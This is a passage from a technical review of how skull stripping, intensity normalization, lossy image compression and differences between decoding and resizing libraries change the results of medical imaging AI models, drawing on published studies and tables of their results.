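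The tools also define the brain differently. SynthStrip includes the cerebrospinal fluid around the brain by default, while d-SynthStrip, a version for children, excludes it. The reference outlines in the study included the fluid, so part of the difference in scores comes from the differing definitions rather than mistakes.

The definition of a brain mask can affect later normalization as much as a masking error, because some masks include fluid, which is bright on T2 scans. The brain in the earlier example had a mean of 500 and an SD of 100. If fluid with a value of 1500 makes up 10% of a larger mask, the mean rises to 600 and the SD to about 315. A brain voxel with a value of 600 then scores 0 instead of +1.0, even though both masks could be correct by their own definitions. Schulz and colleagues measured the masks but did not feed them to another network, so the size of the effect on a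 diagnosis is unknown.

### Why a "negligible" effect doesn't make a step optional

Kondrateva and colleagues reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the tumour results above. They compared eight pipelines for outlining brain tumours, using three datasets and two types of network, and found that most of the usual steps added nothing. These are nnU-Net's mean Dice scores for some of them:

| Pipeline | Glioblastoma, 102 patients | Glioblastoma before radiotherapy, 180 patients | Low-grade glioma, 38 patients |
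|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling to 1 mm | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Resampling and bias field correction | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Resampling and histogram matching | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Resampling and skull stripping | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Bias field correction and histogram matching did not significantly improve nnU-Net on any dataset, and bias field correction made it significantly worse on the first. Skull stripping significantly improved nnU-Net on the second and third. On the low-grade gliomas, skull stripping also cut the average error in tumour volume from 32 to 19 mL. Bias field correction raised the score of the other network, UNETR, from 0.67 to 0.72 on the second dataset.

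Kondrateva and colleagues trained a new network for every pipeline and tested it on scans from the same pipeline, so their results suggest that a developer can often leave bias field correction out of a new product, but not that a hospital can leave it out of an existing one. They also turned off data augmentation, the random changes to training images that might have made a network more tolerant. The comparison with Pacheco and colleagues illustrates the difference between choosing a step and mismatching it. In the table above, nnU-Net lost 0.02 to 0.07 when retrained without skull stripping, while a network that received masks from an unsuitable tool lost up to 0.19.

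### Alzheimer's disease and the edge of the mask

Skull stripping can also create the feature that a network learns. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained networks to distinguish patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people of similar age, using 990 scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 controls. Average accuracy was 81.6% with stripped scans and 71.1% with unstripped ones.

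The pipeline divided every scan by its white matter peak before applying the brain mask. The brain therefore had the same values in both versions, so normalization does not explain the gap.

Tinauer and colleagues then removed nearly all the detail by turning each scan into pure black and white. Accuracy on skull-stripped scans stayed between 78.1% and 81.6%, depending on the threshold. Heat maps showed that the networks relied heavily on the edge of the brain, where the mask creates a sharp boundary with the black background. The researchers call this shortcut learning, meaning that a network uses an easy cue instead of the intended one.

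That description is partly open to dispute. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and the edge of a brain mask shows shrinkage, so the cue has a medical basis. But software draws that edge, and a different tool could move it. If a brain were a sphere of radius 65 mm, a tool that cut 1 mm deeper would reduce its volume by about 4.5%, and a network might mistake the change for disease. The study did not test this, since it trained and tested each network on the same type of image.

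According to the abstract, accuracy remained stable across image types. That is hard to reconcile with a gap of more than ten percentage points between stripped and unstripped scans, although most statistical comparisons between individual training runs were not significant.

The earlier study by Tinauer and colleagues, which divided intensities by 450, found a similar gap with 128 patients and 290 controls. Without registration, stripping raised balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, from 71.3% to 77.7%. Deformable registration alone raised it to 77.6%, and both steps together raised it to 82.1%. But a network did not need stripped scans to do well if its training penalized reliance on areas outside the brain. A network trained this way reached 86.2% on unstripped scans with a simpler, linear registration.

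### Brain MRI foundation models

A foundation model is a large network that developers pretrain on many scans and then adapt to different tasks. The people who adapt it may know little about how those scans were preprocessed. Some robustness tests change the scan but keep the preprocessing the same. *BrainDINO* (2026) describes one that altered the contrast of raw scans, or added a bias field, before the normal preprocessing. Two other studies from 2026 changed the preprocessing itself.

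In *How Much MRI Preprocessing Is Enough?*, Pang, Tang and colleagues (2026) pretrained the same network on 20,000 brain scans at several levels of preprocessing. The light level standardized the orientation and voxel grid, clipped extreme intensities and converted intensities to z-scores. The heavy level added N4 bias field correction, skull stripping and registration to a template. Heavy preprocessing took 89 seconds per scan instead of 5, which would give a hospital a reason to skip the added steps.

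They then froze the networks and used them to detect cognitive impairment in 235 scans, with all four combinations of light and heavy preprocessing. These are the AUCs for a network that had learned to predict a summary of hidden parts of the scan:

| | Tested on light | Tested on heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on light | 0.676 | 0.729 |
| Pretrained on heavy | 0.638 | 0.753 |

The AUC of the network trained on heavily preprocessed scans fell by 0.116 when it was applied to lightly processed ones. Split as before, 0.078 of this loss comes from the lighter preprocessing itself and 0.038 from the mismatch. The AUC of a second network, trained to reconstruct the hidden parts voxel by voxel, fell from 0.746 to 0.657.

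In the opposite mismatch, the network pretrained on lightly processed scans did better on heavily processed ones, probably because alignment and stripping made the signs of impairment easier to find. With only 235 scans, all these differences are uncertain. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the two matched combinations ran from −0.037 to 0.209.

The experiment may also understate the risk for a finished product, because Pang and colleagues trained a new simple classifier on top of the frozen network for each combination, using scans preprocessed the same way as the test scans. A hospital that installs a finished product cannot adapt it this way.

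Leaving out intensity normalization during pretraining made the calculations break down before the network had gone through all the scans once, so the failure was obvious. The same omission in a trained network could cause a silent failure.

Luu and Tuchinov isolated the effect of normalization. They froze several pretrained networks, trained a simple classifier on all but one of their datasets to recognise the type of MRI image, and tested it on the one left out. Replacing 3DINO's percentile scaling with z-scores lowered its average balanced accuracy on new datasets from 0.72 to 0.62. MedicalNet, which normally takes z-scores, improved from 0.44 to 0.60 with percentile scaling. The normalization used in pretraining is not always the best, and a developer can find that out only by testing.

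When the training and test scans came from the same dataset, 3DINO's accuracy fell only from 0.97 to 0.94. A developer who tested the change only on scans from the same dataset would have missed the larger loss on scans from other datasets.

Skull stripping explained less of the difference between networks. BrainIAC and BrainFM were trained on stripped scans, while 10 of the 17 datasets in the study were unstripped. Across the ten datasets with several types of image, BrainIAC averaged 0.50 and BrainFM 0.55. On the five of these that were stripped, they scored only slightly higher, at 0.55 and 0.64, while 3DINO scored 0.81.

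Scans from different sources can also remain different after identical preprocessing. Luu and colleagues processed healthy brain scans from two public collections with the same pipeline of skull stripping, N4 bias correction, registration and normalization. They passed a slice from each brain through a network trained on ordinary photographs, and 84% of its 1,024 output features still differed significantly between the collections. A hospital that finds such a difference between its scans and the training data can't conclude from it that the preprocessing is wrong.

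## Does lossy compression change a model's predictions?

Skull stripping and normalization are part of the model's own pipeline, but images are often compressed before they reach it. Lossless compression shrinks a file while preserving every pixel exactly. Lossy compression saves more space by discarding some of the image information, so a network trained on originals may receive slightly different pixels in the hospital. The compression ratio is the original file size divided by the compressed size, so a 30 MB image saved as 3 MB has a ratio of 10:1.

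### How JPEG discards detail

JPEG, one of the most widely used lossy formats, processes a colour image in five steps:

1. Colour conversion turns each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value (0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B) and two colour values, called chroma.
2. Chroma subsampling stores the colour values at a lower resolution, since the eye is less sensitive to fine detail in colour than in brightness. The 4:2:2 setting halves the resolution horizontally, and 4:2:0 halves it in both directions.
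3. Block division cuts the image into squares of 8 × 8 pixels.
4. The discrete cosine transform rewrites the 64 values in each block as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient is the strength of one wave pattern, from uniform grey to a fine checkerboard.
5. Quantization divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number.

The file stores these whole numbers, and the decoder multiplies them by the same steps:

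restored coefficient = step × round(coefficient / step).

Nearly all the loss comes from subsampling and quantization. X-ray, CT and MRI images are normally greyscale, so only the last three steps apply to them, but images of microscope slides go through all five.

A quality setting from 1 to 100 determines the rounding steps, which are generally larger for finer patterns. Suppose one pixel in an otherwise uniform block is 40 grey levels brighter than its neighbours, like a tiny calcification. The transform spreads the spot over all 64 coefficients and changes each by at most 10, so a fine-pattern coefficient with a step above 20 rounds to zero. At quality 50, the standard steps for brightness run from 10 to 121, so most of the spot's coefficients round to zero and only a faint smear remains.

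JPEG 2000 uses a wavelet transform, which represents the image at several resolutions and doesn't divide it into 8 × 8 blocks as JPEG does. Users can set a target compression ratio in JPEG 2000, but only a quality level in JPEG. According to *Determining optimal medical image compression*, the ratio at a given JPEG quality varies with the complexity of the image, and quality 50 corresponds to roughly 15:1.

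### Where images get compressed

DICOM supports both lossless and lossy compression, and a PACS may hold several versions of one image. *Perceived Sufficiency of Full-Field Digital Mammograms* describes a system that keeps a lossless original and makes lossy copies at ratios of up to 100:1. Users choose a version according to clinical need and network speed. An AI tool on a slow connection could therefore receive a lossy copy even though the archive has the original.

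Lossy compression is also common in teleradiology, where a hospital sends scans elsewhere for reading. *Image Downsizing and Compression Impacts on AI-based Medical Image Classification* (2026) considers the AI equivalent, in which a remote clinic with few resources sends images to a model in the cloud.

Developers compress images too. *LiteGPT* (2024), which presents a chest X-ray model, converted DICOM files to 8-bit JPEG to save disk space, which discards grey levels as well as fine detail. In pathology, the scanner usually compresses the slide image. *Learned Image Compression and Restoration for Digital Pathology* (2025) reports that even its reference images were lossy.

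Professional guidelines set compression limits for human readers. *Lossy Image Compression in a Preclinical Multimodal Imaging Study* gives recommended maximum ratios of 5:1 to 12:1 for CT and 5:1 to 24:1 for MRI. The Canadian Association of Radiologists based its limits on a study with 100 readers. *Breaking Barriers in Emerging Biomedical Applications* notes that the association expressly excluded computer-aided diagnosis.

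According to *Workflow Challenges of Enterprise Imaging*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) forbids lossy compression of mammograms for storage, transmission or final reading, though it allows lossy copies of earlier examinations for comparison. For other radiology images, it requires a label on the display with the approximate compression ratio. Radiologists can therefore see that an image was compressed, but a network that receives only the pixels does not get this information.

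### Compressing an image twice

Suppose a coefficient is 37 and the step is 16. Since 37 / 16 is about 2.3, the file stores 2 and the decoder restores 32. If another program compresses the image again with the same step, 32 / 16 is exactly 2 and the coefficient stays at 32.

If the second program uses a finer step of 10, it divides 32 by 10 and rounds the result, 3.2, to 3, which the decoder restores as 30. The error has grown from 5 to 7, even though the second pass had the higher quality. A single pass with a step of 10 would have given 40, an error of 3. A finer step adds no error if it divides the old one evenly, so a step of 8 would leave the coefficient at 32.

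Repeating the original step protects the image only if the blocks also stay in the same place. If a program crops or rearranges the image so that the grid shifts by a few pixels, each new block contains parts of several old ones and has new coefficients to round.

### Microscope slides converted to DICOM

In *Lossy DICOM conversion may affect AI performance* (2025), Mayer, Fliedner and colleagues tested the effect of recompression on pathology AI. Their hospital's scanners save slides as overlapping JPEG tiles at quality 80, in a proprietary format called MRXS. Most DICOM viewers expect tiles that do not overlap, so a converter has to decode the tiles, stitch them together, cut the resulting image into new tiles and compress it a second time.

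They converted slides of bladder, ovarian and prostate tissue with two programs. SlideMaster, the scanner manufacturer's converter, compresses at quality 80. The open-source wsidicomizer uses quality 90 by default, which made the files about 250 MB larger on average but could not restore detail the scanner had already discarded.

A pathologist and several scientists compared the original and converted versions side by side and saw no difference. But for each tissue, at least one of four networks learned to distinguish original from converted tiles, and wsidicomizer's tiles were generally easier to identify than SlideMaster's. Heat maps suggested that one network relied on blurry areas.

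Mayer and colleagues mainly tested whether conversion changed a diagnosis. They trained networks to classify small tiles as cancerous or healthy, using slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection. They then ran the networks on the original and converted versions of their own hospital's slides. They repeated the training 50 times in each of 64 scenarios, which combined four types of network, two resolutions and eight training sets.

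In 59 of the 64 scenarios, conversion made no significant difference. In the worst of the other five, accuracy fell by about 4% and AUC by 0.07. This happened with wsidicomizer's images at the lower resolution, in a network that used Virchow, a pathology foundation model, and had only 17 bladder slides for training. Some of the other significant changes were improvements.

A loss of 0.07 in AUC would matter in a diagnostic product, although Mayer and colleagues call the differences minimal. How often other hospitals would see such a loss is unclear, because the bladder test used 17 slides from a single hospital. The 50 repeats show that the loss recurred across training runs, but they don't show whether it would recur on other slides.

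They also did the reverse, training models on original or converted slides from their hospital and testing them on the public collection. Only two of 24 scenarios differed significantly, and in both, AUC was slightly higher after training on converted slides. Conversion therefore seems safe for building training collections, but an existing model needs to be checked again before it runs on converted slides.

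Mayer and colleagues hypothesize that recompressing at the original quality is better than using a higher one, because wsidicomizer at quality 90 changed results more often than SlideMaster at quality 80. The arithmetic above shows how this could happen, but the two programs also differ in chroma subsampling, stitching and probably how they make reduced copies of the slide. Even with SlideMaster's compression settings, wsidicomizer produced low-resolution images that were less similar to the originals than SlideMaster's were. The worst result also came at low resolution, so resizing may be part of the cause. Mayer and colleagues did not run the diagnostic networks on the images made with matched settings, which would have helped to separate the effect of compression settings from that of resizing.

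To avoid the problem, they suggest running the AI on the original file before conversion, or converting with lossless compression. Lossless files would be three to four times as large.

### Different compression in training and use

In an earlier study, *Deep Learning on Lossily Compressed Pathology Images* (2022), Fischer, Neher and colleagues trained and tested several classifiers at many JPEG quality settings. Certain pairs of training and deployment settings made classification worse, an effect that Mayer and colleagues describe as potentially severe.

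Radiology has a complete set of such comparisons for mammograms. Jo, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of image compression on deep learning-based mammogram classification*, trained a small network to recognise cancer, using mammograms from 9,111 women. They compressed the images with JPEG 2000 at ten ratios from 15:1 to 11,000:1, and tested each trained network at every ratio. These are some of the AUCs:

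| Training images | Tested uncompressed | Tested at 1,000:1 | Tested at 5,000:1 | Tested at 10,000:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 5,000:1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 10,000:1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

At 5,000:1, the network trained on uncompressed images lost 0.03. Training at that ratio recovered the full loss, so the loss came from the mismatch between training and test images. At 10,000:1, the network trained on uncompressed images lost 0.14, of which 0.08 came from the mismatch and 0.06 from lost detail that retraining could not recover. Training on heavily compressed images and testing on less compressed ones did little or no harm. Jo and colleagues also found that training on a mixture of ratios improved results on the most compressed images.

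These thresholds are far too generous to use as a guide. A 16-bit mammogram of 4,096 × 3,328 pixels takes up about 27 MB, and compressing it at 5,000:1 would leave only about 5 KB. The network could tolerate this partly because Jo and colleagues shrank every image to 30% of its original size after compression, which removes much of the fine detail from the uncompressed images too. Large areas of a mammogram are also black background, which takes up almost no space when compressed, so the breast itself loses less than the ratio suggests. A product that detects tiny calcifications at full resolution would probably fail at much lower compression ratios.

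### CT, MRI and chest X-rays

Compressing CT and MRI scans by up to about 20:1 seems to have little effect on how well models outline organs and tumours. Kurmukov, Zavolovich and colleagues (2024) tested JPEG 2000 on four public collections in *The Effect of Lossy Compression on 3D Medical Images Segmentation*. An nnU-Net trained on uncompressed abdominal CT had a Dice score of 0.971 on scans compressed at 2:1, 0.969 at 20:1 and 0.946 at 50:1. The score of a second network, Swin UNETR, also held steady up to 20:1, though it was only 0.614 to begin with.

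When Kurmukov and colleagues trained and tested a lower-resolution network at the same compression ratio, the average score over 15 organs fell from 0.87 without compression to 0.86 at 20:1 and 0.80 at 50:1. Scores for individual organs fell by up to 0.03 at 20:1, although the paper reports no loss at that ratio, and by up to 0.16 at 50:1.

Two radiologists in the same study could not tell uncompressed images from those compressed at 5:1 or less, but they were better at telling them apart at 10:1 and 20:1. For this task, radiologists can see compression at ratios too low to noticeably affect the network. Mayer and colleagues found the opposite when they trained networks to detect compression itself.

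Kohzai, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Irreversible Compression on the Pulmonary Nodule Detection Rate*, came closest to testing what happens in a hospital. They used the hospital's PACS to compress chest X-rays of 335 patients who had surgery for lung nodules, then ran EIRL X-ray Lung Nodule, a commercial product, at its default threshold.

| Compression | Patients whose nodule the product found | False-positive rate |
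|---|---|---|
| None | 188 (56.1%) | 13% |
| 10:1 | 184 (54.9%) | 13% |
| 50:1 | 175 (52.2%) | 10% |

The loss of four nodules at 10:1 was not statistically significant, but the loss of 13 at 50:1 was. These are net figures, so the product may have missed more of the nodules it first detected and found some it had first missed. False positives also fell at 50:1, so compression may have lowered the product's scores in general, just as a change in image processing shifted the scores of the mammography tool described earlier. If so, lowering the threshold might recover some of the missed nodules, but Kohzai and colleagues did not test this.

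About 90% of the nodules were malignant, and all had looked suspicious enough for surgery. Screening patients tend to have smaller and fainter nodules, which could be more sensitive to compression. The study provides little evidence about ground-glass nodules, the faintest type, because the product found only 8 of 46 even without compression.

### Microscope slides at higher ratios

Networks that outline tumours on microscope slides begin to lose accuracy at around 10:1. Ji, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating JPEG2000 compression effects on prediction accuracy and storage efficiency*, trained four networks on losslessly saved tiles from 86 lung cancer slides, then tested them on JPEG 2000 copies. The table gives Dice scores for three of them:

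| Compression ratio | U-Net with MobileNetV3 | U-Net with ResNet-50 | SegFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lossless | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 10:1 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 20:1 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 40:1 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 80:1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Two networks with almost the same score on lossless images can therefore differ by 0.20 at 80:1. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of network. SegFormer is a transformer, which relates distant parts of an image, while the U-Nets are convolutional and build on local patterns. That explanation fits MobileNetV3 but not ResNet-50, a convolutional network that lost 0.22 at 80:1 and ended level with SegFormer, so a hospital can't infer how well a product tolerates compression from its network type.

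Compression can also lower a model's confidence before it changes the Dice score. In one example tile, SegFormer's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.68 at 20:1 compression but stayed above the 0.5 cut-off, so the tile still counted as tumour. By 40:1, confidence had fallen below the cut-off.

Chen, Janowczyk and Madabhushi (2020), in *Quantitative Assessment of the Effects of Compression on Deep Learning*, found broadly similar limits in older networks for three pathology tasks. Compressing files by 85%, a ratio of about 7:1, preserved 95% of the networks' performance. Performance fell steeply only beyond roughly 20:1 to 25:1, close to the point where pathologists became uncomfortable doing the same tasks.

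In one of the tasks, Chen and colleagues also used the outlines of cell nuclei to calculate features such as their shape and spacing, which can help predict how a disease will develop. Many of these features changed at compression levels too mild to change the outlines' F1 score. A product that bases its predictions on these features could therefore make wrong predictions while its outlines still look accurate.

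### Exceptions at mild compression

Some results conflict with the apparent safety of ratios around 10:1. Ridley's *Lossy compression has little effect on 3D, but big effect on CAD* reports a 2011 test at the University of Mainz with 30 lung CT examinations at 8:1, 10:1 and 15:1. As the ratio rose, detection software missed more findings and raised more false alarms. In the same year, SSK, Germany's radiation protection commission, cited earlier studies in which nodule software tolerated 48:1, but called those results controversial. The software in all these studies predates the neural networks now in use, so neither result is a good guide to current products, but the disagreement is a reason to test each product separately.

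*A Perspective on Deep Vision Performance with Standard Image and Video Codecs* (2024) reports that a standard network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 1.9% at JPEG quality 90 and 3.1% at quality 80. The same settings made no significant difference in most of Mayer and colleagues' scenarios. The task probably explains much of the gap. The photographs belong to 1,000 categories, many of them nearly alike, so a small change in the pixels can easily change the answer, whereas the slides had only two categories. A medical model that distinguishes many similar diseases may also be more sensitive to compression than a two-category model.

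*Using Compressed JPEG and JPEG2000 Medical Images in Deep Learning* (2024), a review, concluded that the evidence was too limited to set a general compression threshold. The newer studies support mild compression for the tasks they tested, but they mostly report averages. A chest X-ray product whose detection rate barely changes at 10:1 compression can still miss a nodule it would have found in the original image.

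## Can a different software library or version change the result?

A hospital's software may decode and resize an image differently from the developer's, even if both start with exactly the same compressed file. Developers usually do these steps with functions from libraries of ready-made code, and functions with the same name in two libraries can return different arrays. Li, Dakkak and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking*, call the resulting failures "silent errors" and note that a wrong input size stops the program, whereas a wrong decoder or resizing method does not.

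*Resizing method matters* (2021), a developer's notebook, describes a case outside medicine. The developer trained an image classifier with the fastai library, which the production system didn't include. Rewriting the preprocessing with TorchVision, PyTorch's image library, significantly reduced performance. The developer first suspected fastai, but the title suggests that the resizing method was the cause.

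### Decoding the same JPEG file

The JPEG standard does not require decoders to agree on every bit. Some libraries use a fast approximation of the inverse cosine transform, which turns the stored coefficients back into pixels. Libraries also use slightly different constants to convert the stored brightness and colour values to red, green and blue. According to Li and colleagues, the Python Imaging Library (PIL, now maintained as Pillow) and OpenCV, two common image libraries, calculate red as follows:

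PIL: R = Y + 1.402 × (Cr − 128)

OpenCV: R = Y + 1.403 × (Cr − 128)

Y is the brightness and Cr is one of the two chroma values. Cr runs from 0 to 255, so the results differ by at most 0.13 grey levels, and rounding removes most of the differences. In a greyscale image converted this way, Cr is 128 and the difference disappears, so only the approximate transform could still change an X-ray.

*Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested how the choice of image decoder affected 13 trained networks on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. Each network's accuracy varied by no more than 0.04 percentage points across Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg, but was 0.7 to 2.0 points higher with DALI, Nvidia's image-loading library.

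This is probably because the networks were trained on images decoded by DALI. Wang and colleagues give Pillow as the training decoder, but *SysNoise* (2023), a later study with Wang as corresponding author, lists the same accuracy for several of the networks and states that training used DALI.

Wang and colleagues also trained their own networks. One trained on images decoded with Pillow scored 76.4% when tested with Pillow and 75.3% with FFmpeg. Retraining on images decoded with FFmpeg raised the FFmpeg score to 76.3%, so nearly all the loss came from the mismatch between training and testing. The earlier test showed no such gap between Pillow and FFmpeg, which suggests that the effect depends on how the software calls the decoder.

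For lossless formats, two correct decoders should return identical stored values, so any difference points to a bug or an added conversion.

### Why one library returns black and another white

Suppose software uses nearest-neighbour sampling to shrink a row of six alternating white and black pixels to three. If the input pixels are at positions 0 to 5, starting with white, the centres of the output pixels fall at 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5, each halfway between a white pixel and a black one. A library that rounds these positions down copies pixels 0, 2 and 4, which are all white, while one that rounds up copies pixels 1, 3 and 5, which are all black. Averaging each pair of input pixels instead would make all three output pixels grey.

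Wang and colleagues designed a synthetic 6 × 6 image to magnify the difference between libraries. Pillow turned it completely black, and OpenCV turned it completely white. On photographs, a network trained on images resized with Pillow's nearest-neighbour method scored 75.99% with Pillow and 75.97% with OpenCV, presumably because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar.

The position of the output pixels can also vary. Some functions line up the first input pixel with the first output pixel, while others line up the centres of the two images. When software shrinks an image by a factor of k, the first rule places output pixel n at input position kn, and the second places it at

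kn + (k − 1) / 2.

Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, notes that this second formula also shifts the centre when the sizes don't divide evenly, so exact centring needs a further correction. With k = 8, the two rules differ by 3.5 input pixels, a little under half an output pixel. That would rarely change a classification. But if software used the wrong rule to map a tumour outline back onto an X-ray with 0.15 mm pixels, the outline would be off by about 0.5 mm along each axis.

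### Shrinking with and without antialiasing

Antialiasing makes a larger difference. If software shrinks an image eightfold in both directions, each output pixel represents 64 input pixels, but bilinear interpolation without antialiasing uses only the four nearest. With antialiasing, the software widens the filter in proportion to the shrinking, so every input pixel contributes.

Suppose an X-ray contains a calcification one pixel wide and 100 grey levels brighter than its surroundings. Without antialiasing, it disappears in 15 out of 16 possible positions and raises one output pixel by 25 levels in the remaining position. With antialiasing, it always leaves a faint smear that raises no pixel by more than 1.4 levels.

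Antialiasing also changes the noise. If the noise in each pixel is independent, shrinking an image eightfold reduces the noise's standard deviation to about 8% of the original with antialiasing, but only to 50% without it. A network trained on antialiased images would receive images with six times as much noise if the deployed software skipped antialiasing.

Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, compared libraries by shrinking a picture of a circle eightfold. PIL widened its filter automatically. OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow did not by default at the time, and their output looked much like nearest-neighbour sampling. When the researchers shrank photographs and enlarged them again, PIL's versions were closer to the originals, especially after heavy shrinking.

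The libraries still resize images differently when antialiasing is turned on in all of them. Shocher reports that Pillow, PyTorch and JAX (another Google framework) widen the interpolation filter, while scikit-image, a scientific image library, first blurs the image with a Gaussian filter. OpenCV's cubic and Lanczos methods use a filter of fixed width, and its "area" method averages over the area that each output pixel covers.

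### Rounding, channel order and precision

Resizing an image produces decimal pixel values, which software must convert to whole numbers to store them in 8 bits. A value of 99.7 becomes 100 if the software rounds it and 99 if it drops the decimals. Dropping decimals darkens an image by half a grey level on average, which is small compared with the effect of antialiasing.

Rounding at the wrong point can do much more damage. Many pipelines normalize 8-bit values to the range from −1 to 1, so that 200 becomes 200 / 127.5 − 1 = 0.57. If the code stores the normalized values as whole numbers before converting them to decimals, 0.57 becomes 0 or 1 and almost all the detail disappears. Li and colleagues list the order of normalization and conversion to decimals among the details developers often fail to document.

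Libraries also differ in the order of the colour channels. OpenCV returns blue, green and red, while most other libraries return red, green and blue. Swapping red and blue has no effect on an X-ray if all three channels hold the same values, but it changes the colours in an image of a microscope slide. Pathologists commonly use stains that colour cell nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink. A pink pixel with red, green and blue values of 230, 150 and 190 becomes 190, 150 and 230, a violet closer to the colour of nuclei.

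The three channels can also come first or last in the array, as 3 × 224 × 224 or 224 × 224 × 3. To convert between the two, the software has to reorder the values. If it only relabels the dimensions, the array has the right shape but the image is scrambled. When Li and colleagues used the wrong layout with Inception-v3, an image classifier, its predictions changed greatly.

Numerical precision usually matters less. Networks normally use 32-bit floating-point numbers, but some hardware is faster with 16-bit ones (half precision). For normalized values between 0.5 and 1, the rounding error in half precision is at most 0.00024, about a sixteenth of one grey level in an 8-bit image. But the error grows with the value. Between 2,048 and 4,096, half precision can store only even whole numbers, and it can't store any finite number above 65,504. If software converted a 16-bit X-ray to half precision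 before normalizing it, white pixels at 65,535 would become infinite.

### What SysNoise measured

*SysNoise* reports tests of more than 20 networks, each trained with one set of software and then run with others. The preprocessing changes covered four decoders, 11 resizing methods from Pillow and OpenCV, and conversion to a video colour format and back. Other changes affected processing inside the network, including lower numerical precision, how pooling layers round their output size, and how the network enlarges its internal maps.

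The table gives losses for four of the networks. Classification scores are percentages of correct answers. Detection scores are mean average precision, which measures from 0 to 100 how well a network finds and labels objects. A dash means the paper gives no result for that combination.

| | ResNet-50, classification | MCUNet, classification | ViT-Base, classification | Faster R-CNN, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
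| Original score | 76.39 | 63.40 | 84.63 | 37.36 |
| Loss from decoder (average) | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Loss from resizing (worst method) | 1.69 | 9.31 | 0.74 | 3.15 |
| Loss from colour conversion | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Loss from half precision | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | – |
| Loss from 8-bit integers | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.12 | 0.10 |
| Loss from rounding in pooling | 1.24 | – | – | 3.14 |
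| Loss from enlarging internal maps | – | – | – | 1.66 |
| Loss from calculating boxes | – | – | – | 2.39 |
| Loss from all changes combined | 3.95 | 9.97 | 2.89 | 10.67 |

The two largest combined losses, 9.97 points in classification and 10.67 in detection, have different causes. The classification loss was in MCUNet, a tiny network for microcontrollers, where resizing alone could lower accuracy by 9.31 points. In detection, the individual losses from preprocessing add up to about 3.3 points, compared with 7.3 from changes inside the network or in the final step that calculates boxes around objects. A hospital that moved such a detection model to different hardware could therefore lose accuracy even if the input array matched the developer's exactly.

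This was even clearer in the networks that outlined objects in street scenes. No preprocessing change lowered their scores by more than 0.06 points, but changing how they enlarged their internal maps lowered the scores by 2.7 to 3.9 points.

Half precision changed no classification score by more than 0.05 points, so its effect by itself is numerical noise. Using 8-bit integers lowered ResNet-50's score by only 0.06 points alone but by 1.09 points when added to the other changes, so testing each change separately can underestimate the combined loss.

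The resizing losses include changes that nobody would expect to be harmless, such as replacing bilinear interpolation with nearest-neighbour sampling. To isolate the effect of the library, the method has to stay the same. Wang and colleagues' results allow this comparison for ResNet-50:

| | Tested on Pillow bilinear | Tested on OpenCV bilinear |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Pillow bilinear | 76.57% | 75.35% |
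| Trained on OpenCV bilinear | 75.84% | 76.68% |

Switching the first network from Pillow to OpenCV lowered its score by 1.2 points, and retraining recovered the full loss. With cubic interpolation, the same switch lowered the score by 1.9 points. By comparison, switching from Pillow bilinear to nearest-neighbour sampling lowered it by about 4.4 points.

These results come from photographs and older networks, so they are only a rough guide to medical products. A typical ImageNet photograph is about 500 pixels wide and needs little shrinking, whereas a chest X-ray 2,500 pixels wide shrinks about elevenfold to reach 224 pixels, so antialiasing could matter more for the X-ray. But, as with compression, a product with only two possible answers may be less sensitive.

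### Attempts to make networks more tolerant

*SysNoise* also tested whether training could reduce these losses. Data augmentation designed for blur, bad weather and similar changes made ResNet-50 less sensitive to the decoder and to rounding in pooling, but did not help with resizing or lower precision.

Adversarial training, which uses images deliberately altered to fool the network, increased the losses for about 80% of the types of change, but Wang and colleagues had found that it helped with resizing. The strongest version they tested reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across six resizing methods from 2.27 to 0.42 points. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 75.6% to 53.1%, so it would be a poor remedy even if their finding is right.

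A third approach, TENT, adjusts a network during use to make its predictions more confident. With TENT, the average loss that resizing caused in ResNet-50 rose from 0.75 to 4.67 points. The *SysNoise* paper suggests that the changes in the images may have been too small for this kind of adaptation to help.

The most successful approach was to choose the resizing method at random during training. ResNet-50 then scored between 75.8% and 76.4% with all six methods, while the network trained only on Pillow's bilinear images ranged from 72.1% to 76.6%. On Pillow's bilinear images, random selection lowered the score by about 0.4 points. Choosing the decoder at random worked similarly well. The test used the same resizing methods as the training, so it doesn't show whether the score would stay stable with a library that wasn't used in training.

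### Resizing in one step or several

Shocher tested what happens when software resizes an image in stages, as it might if an AI tool received a reduced copy from a PACS and shrank it again. The audit used 50 photographs of 2,047 × 2,047 pixels and reduced them to 255 × 255, either directly or in up to five steps. Two image classifiers then processed both versions. The table gives the share of predictions that differed between direct and five-step resizing, with three crops from each photograph:

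| Library and method | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pillow Lanczos | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Pillow bicubic | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Pillow bilinear | 16.7% | 16.0% |
| OpenCV area | 20.7% | 27.3% |
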